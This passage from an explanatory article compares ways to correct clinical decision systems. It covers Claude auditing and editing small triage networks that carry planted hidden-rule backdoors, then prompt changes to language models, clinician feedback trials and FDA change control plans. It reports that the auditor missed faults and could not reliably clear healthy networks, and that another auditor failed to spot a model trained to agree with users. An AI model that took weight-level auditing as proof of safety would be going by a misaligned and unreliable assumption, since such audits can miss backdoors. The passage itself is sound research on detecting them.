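Fourteen of the 16 repairs did not make any correct decision on the test requests wrong. The other two made 2 and 18 correct decisions wrong. In each case the network sent a workable request to a physicist, which wastes time but is safe. Random edits of the same number and size did far worse, leaving an average error of 51% on the requests that the fault affected.

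Nusrat and Nusrat also repaired the networks by *fine-tuning*, which means continuing to train a model on chosen cases. They used 200,000 requests labelled by the protocol.

| Method | Networks repaired | Parameters changed, of 433 | Correct decisions made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's edits | 16 of 18 | 1 to 53 | 0 to 18 |
| Fine-tuning at a constant rate | 18 of 18 | 378 to 431 | 0 to 2,538 |
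| Fine-tuning on the original training schedule | 18 of 18 | 432 or 433 | 0 to 114 |

The better form of fine-tuning took about three seconds and also repaired the trigger networks. But it changes nearly every parameter, so nobody can read the repair. A physicist can check an edit of three parameters by hand, and Nusrat and Nusrat consider this the main advantage of editing.

An edit that changes few parameters is easier to read than one that changes many, but it needs as much testing, because the number of parameters changed is a poor predictor of the number of decisions changed. Claude misdiagnosed one of the trigger networks, and its edit of a single parameter made 1,181 correct decisions wrong, each time letting through a request that a physicist should have seen. An edit of two parameters in a healthy network made 2,018 correct decisions wrong. Fine-tuning on the original schedule changed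 virtually all 433 parameters and typically made three correct decisions wrong.

#### Repairs that failed on other software

Several of Claude's repairs used weights as large as 20 million. They worked in the arithmetic that the researchers first used, but hospitals may run networks in a faster 16-bit format that cannot hold numbers above about 65,500. Every edit with weights of 100,000 or more failed in that format, including two of the three repairs of the jaw rule in the main test.

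In most of these failures, the score became undefined for every request. The network escalates a request only if its score is above zero, and an undefined score is not, so every request went to automated planning, including the impossible ones. A designer could reduce the danger by making the software escalate whenever the score is undefined, but a hospital would still need to test the repaired network in the format it will use.

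#### Clearing a healthy network

Claude was much less reliable when nothing was wrong. Across the main test and an earlier pilot, it examined five healthy networks and cleared only two without being forced to answer. It cleared a third after the researchers demanded a verdict, but called that verdict tentative. It raised a false alarm on the fourth and never reached a conclusion on the fifth. Anthropic's safety filter interrupted five of the eight sessions on healthy networks, which may have made the result worse. Even so, a hospital could not use this auditor to certify a network, because clearing a network requires checking everything, while finding one broken rule is enough to fail it.

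Repairing one fault also does not show that it was the only one. The four faulty networks in the pilot had a second fault that nobody had planted. When a request's only problem was a missing structure, they still passed it to automated planning about a quarter of the time. Claude repaired the jaw rule in all four networks and did not mention the second fault.

Ordinary testing did better at detection. Nusrat and Nusrat ran all 21 networks in the main test on 399,528 requests and compared the decisions with the protocol. The comparison took 0.4 seconds and separated every faulty network from every healthy one. The healthy networks made at most 3 errors each, the trigger networks made 354 to 473, and the other faulty networks made more than 10,000. Two simple statistics on the weights did as well as Claude on these faults. One detected all 12 hidden rules and the other detected all three shifted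 thresholds, although the researchers chose both statistics knowing which kinds of fault to expect.

Testing was this easy because the researchers could write the protocol as code. A department with such a protocol could screen requests with the code and would not need a network. For most clinical tasks nobody can write such a protocol, so the test and the 200,000 labels for fine-tuning are much harder to obtain.

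The networks were also tiny. Claude repaired four larger ones, with 1,377 or 4,801 parameters, but all four had the same fault in the jaw rule. Programs that outline organs on scans have millions of parameters, and planning systems built on language models have billions. Nusrat and Nusrat cite an experiment with a language model of 270 million parameters in which another auditor, GPT-6 Astra, could not tell from the weights which of two copies had been trained to agree with its user. The study shows that an auditor can repair a very small network precisely by reading its weights, but gives little reason to expect the same in the models hospitals buy.

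### Changing a language model's instructions

A hospital that uses a commercial language model can rarely edit the model's weights, but it can change the instructions or add examples. These changes can alter any of the model's answers, even though the weights stay the same.

Kohane (2024), in *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proposed the *Alignment Compliance Index* to measure how far such a change moves a model towards a stated preference. It comes from his experiment with 200 pairs of simulated patients, in which his own choices were the standard. Each of the three language models went through the pairs three times before the change and three times after it. The index is

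ACI = (C_after − C_before) + λ × (P_after − P_before)

C is the model's average kappa with the clinician, and P is its average kappa with itself from one run to the next. The number λ sets how much self-agreement counts, and Kohane set it to 1. A positive index is supposed to mean that the change worked.

| Model and change | Agreement with clinician | Agreement with itself | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
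| GPT-4o, 100 examples | 0.17 to 0.26 | −0.14 to 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Gemini Advanced, 100 examples | 0.23 to 0.14 | 0.26 to 0.01 | −0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 100 examples | 0.17 to 0.05 | 0.09 to −0.16 | −0.37 |
| GPT-4o, told to maximise healthy years of life | 0.17 to 0.09 | −0.14 to 1.00 | 1.07 |

The last row has the highest index in the study, but GPT-4o agreed with the clinician less after the change. GPT-4o scored well because it gave the same answers every time. The instruction also asked for something other than the clinician's own preferences, so a model that followed it perfectly might still have agreed with him less. Anyone who uses the index should report its two parts separately.

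The other results are uncertain too. GPT-4o's agreement with the clinician rose by 0.09, but the standard deviation between runs was 0.17 before the change and 0.12 after it. Kohane ran the experiment in July 2024, and newer models have since replaced all three. The finding that success with one preference did not predict success with another may last longer. In a separate task with clearer differences between patients, GPT-4o reached an index of 0.31 when given examples, but the index fell to −0.48 when Kohane changed the standard so that patients with eye pain always came first. In *The Human Values Project* (2025), he calls for an international effort to collect clinical decisions from many lay and professional people, to provide standards broader than one doctor's opinion.

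Basu tried six changes to GPT-5.2's instructions to make its advice to a heart patient respond more to the patient's stated values. Without these changes, the model's ratings of how aggressive its advice was moved by a total of 8 points across twelve statements of preference. Eight of the statements were expected to move the rating in a particular direction, and four of them did.

| Instruction | Total movement of ratings | Expected direction |
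|---|---|---|
| None | 8 points | 4 of 8 |
| List the patient's values first | 7 points | 4 of 8 or fewer |
| Score each treatment against several criteria | 11 points | 5 of 8 |
| Disclose its own default values | 11 points | 5 of 8 |
| Explain what it would advise a patient with opposite values | 11 points | 4 of 8 |
| Study worked examples | 11 points | 4 of 8 |
| Submit the advice to a second pass as an ethics auditor | 8 points | 4 of 8 |

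The best instructions gained three points in total and moved one more statement in the right direction. None of the differences was statistically significant, and with a single patient the test could have detected only a large effect. Basu suspects developers will have to change the training itself. That would bring back the problem of retraining, because the new model might differ in ways unrelated to patients' values.

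### Correcting clinicians by feedback

Nobody can directly edit a clinician's decision rule, so hospitals usually measure what clinicians do, compare it with a standard and show them the result. Cochrane's review *Audit and feedback*, which covers 292 randomised trials with evidence up to June 2020, gives the best estimate of how well this works. About four-fifths of the trials gave feedback to doctors, and most trials concerned prescribing or ordering tests.

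The median improvement was 2.7 percentage points, and the middle half of the results lay between 0.0 and 8.6. About a quarter of the measured practices therefore did not improve. When the reviewers gave more weight to larger trials, the average improvement was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). If 60 of every 100 patients were getting the recommended treatment, feedback would typically raise that to between 63 and 66.

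Earlier editions reported larger median gains. *Growing Literature, Stagnant Science* gives 7 points for the 2003 edition, and *No more ‘business as usual’ with audit and feedback interventions* gives 4.3 points for a later one with 140 trials. The editions cover different trials, so the decline does not prove that feedback has become less effective, but the median gain has not grown over two decades of additional trials.

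Feedback seems to work better when it concerns the individual clinician rather than the team, compares them with the best performers, is delivered by a colleague they know and includes a specific plan. Clinicians who start from a low level improve more. Surprisingly, repeated feedback was associated with smaller gains. These patterns are tentative because they come mostly from comparisons between trials that differed in other ways, and many trials combined feedback with teaching or reminders.

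The 84% reduction in racial disparity from relabelling the care-management score is a change in a model's scores on stored data, whereas the Cochrane figures describe what clinicians did for patients. The 84% is far larger, which supports Mullainathan's view that software is easier to correct. But a corrected score still has to change somebody's decision, and doctors may respond to a revised alarm as weakly as they do to feedback.

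The trials also provide little evidence about side effects. The reviewers collected results for the practices the feedback targeted. A doctor who orders more of one recommended test might neglect something nobody measured, just as a retrained model might get worse for patients missing from the evaluation data. But a bad correction would probably spread more slowly among clinicians, who each decide how to respond, than through a model used across the hospital.

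### Permission to revise a model

Regulators have to decide how much checking each update needs. Requiring a new application for every change would keep known faults in use for longer, but letting makers change anything would soon leave the original approval with little meaning. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this with the *predetermined change control plan*, in which a maker describes changes before making them.

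The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), the current version of the guidance, recommends that a plan describe the intended changes and the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and assess their effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the application to market the device. Once it has authorised both, the maker can introduce the planned changes without a new application for each one. The guidance covers all three main routes to the American market and sets out when a change still needs a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

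The maker of a program that detects fractures might plan to recalibrate it whenever a hospital buys new scanners. The plan could require at least 200 fractures in each test, a minimum sensitivity for every age group, and a return to the previous version if the recalibrated version fails. Setting these conditions in advance stops the maker from choosing whichever test the new version passes.

Such plans suit changes that a maker can foresee, like recalibration or retraining on newer patients, but are less help with unexpected faults. The developers of the hip-fracture program learned of its trouble with abnormal bones only from an audit, so they could hardly have described the repair beforehand. A broad plan that allowed "retraining to correct errors" would cover it, but the FDA would learn very little from that plan about what the next version might do.

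Other countries may adopt similar rules. An international forum of device regulators has finalised a document on how to adopt them, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

Language models make it harder to plan ahead, because a medical product may be built on a general model that another company supplies and updates. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, and invited comments until 19 October. According to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper raises the possibility that makers will have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own product, but it doesn't yet set policy. Until there is a policy, a hospital that has tested such a product needs to know whether the supplier has since changed the underlying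 model.
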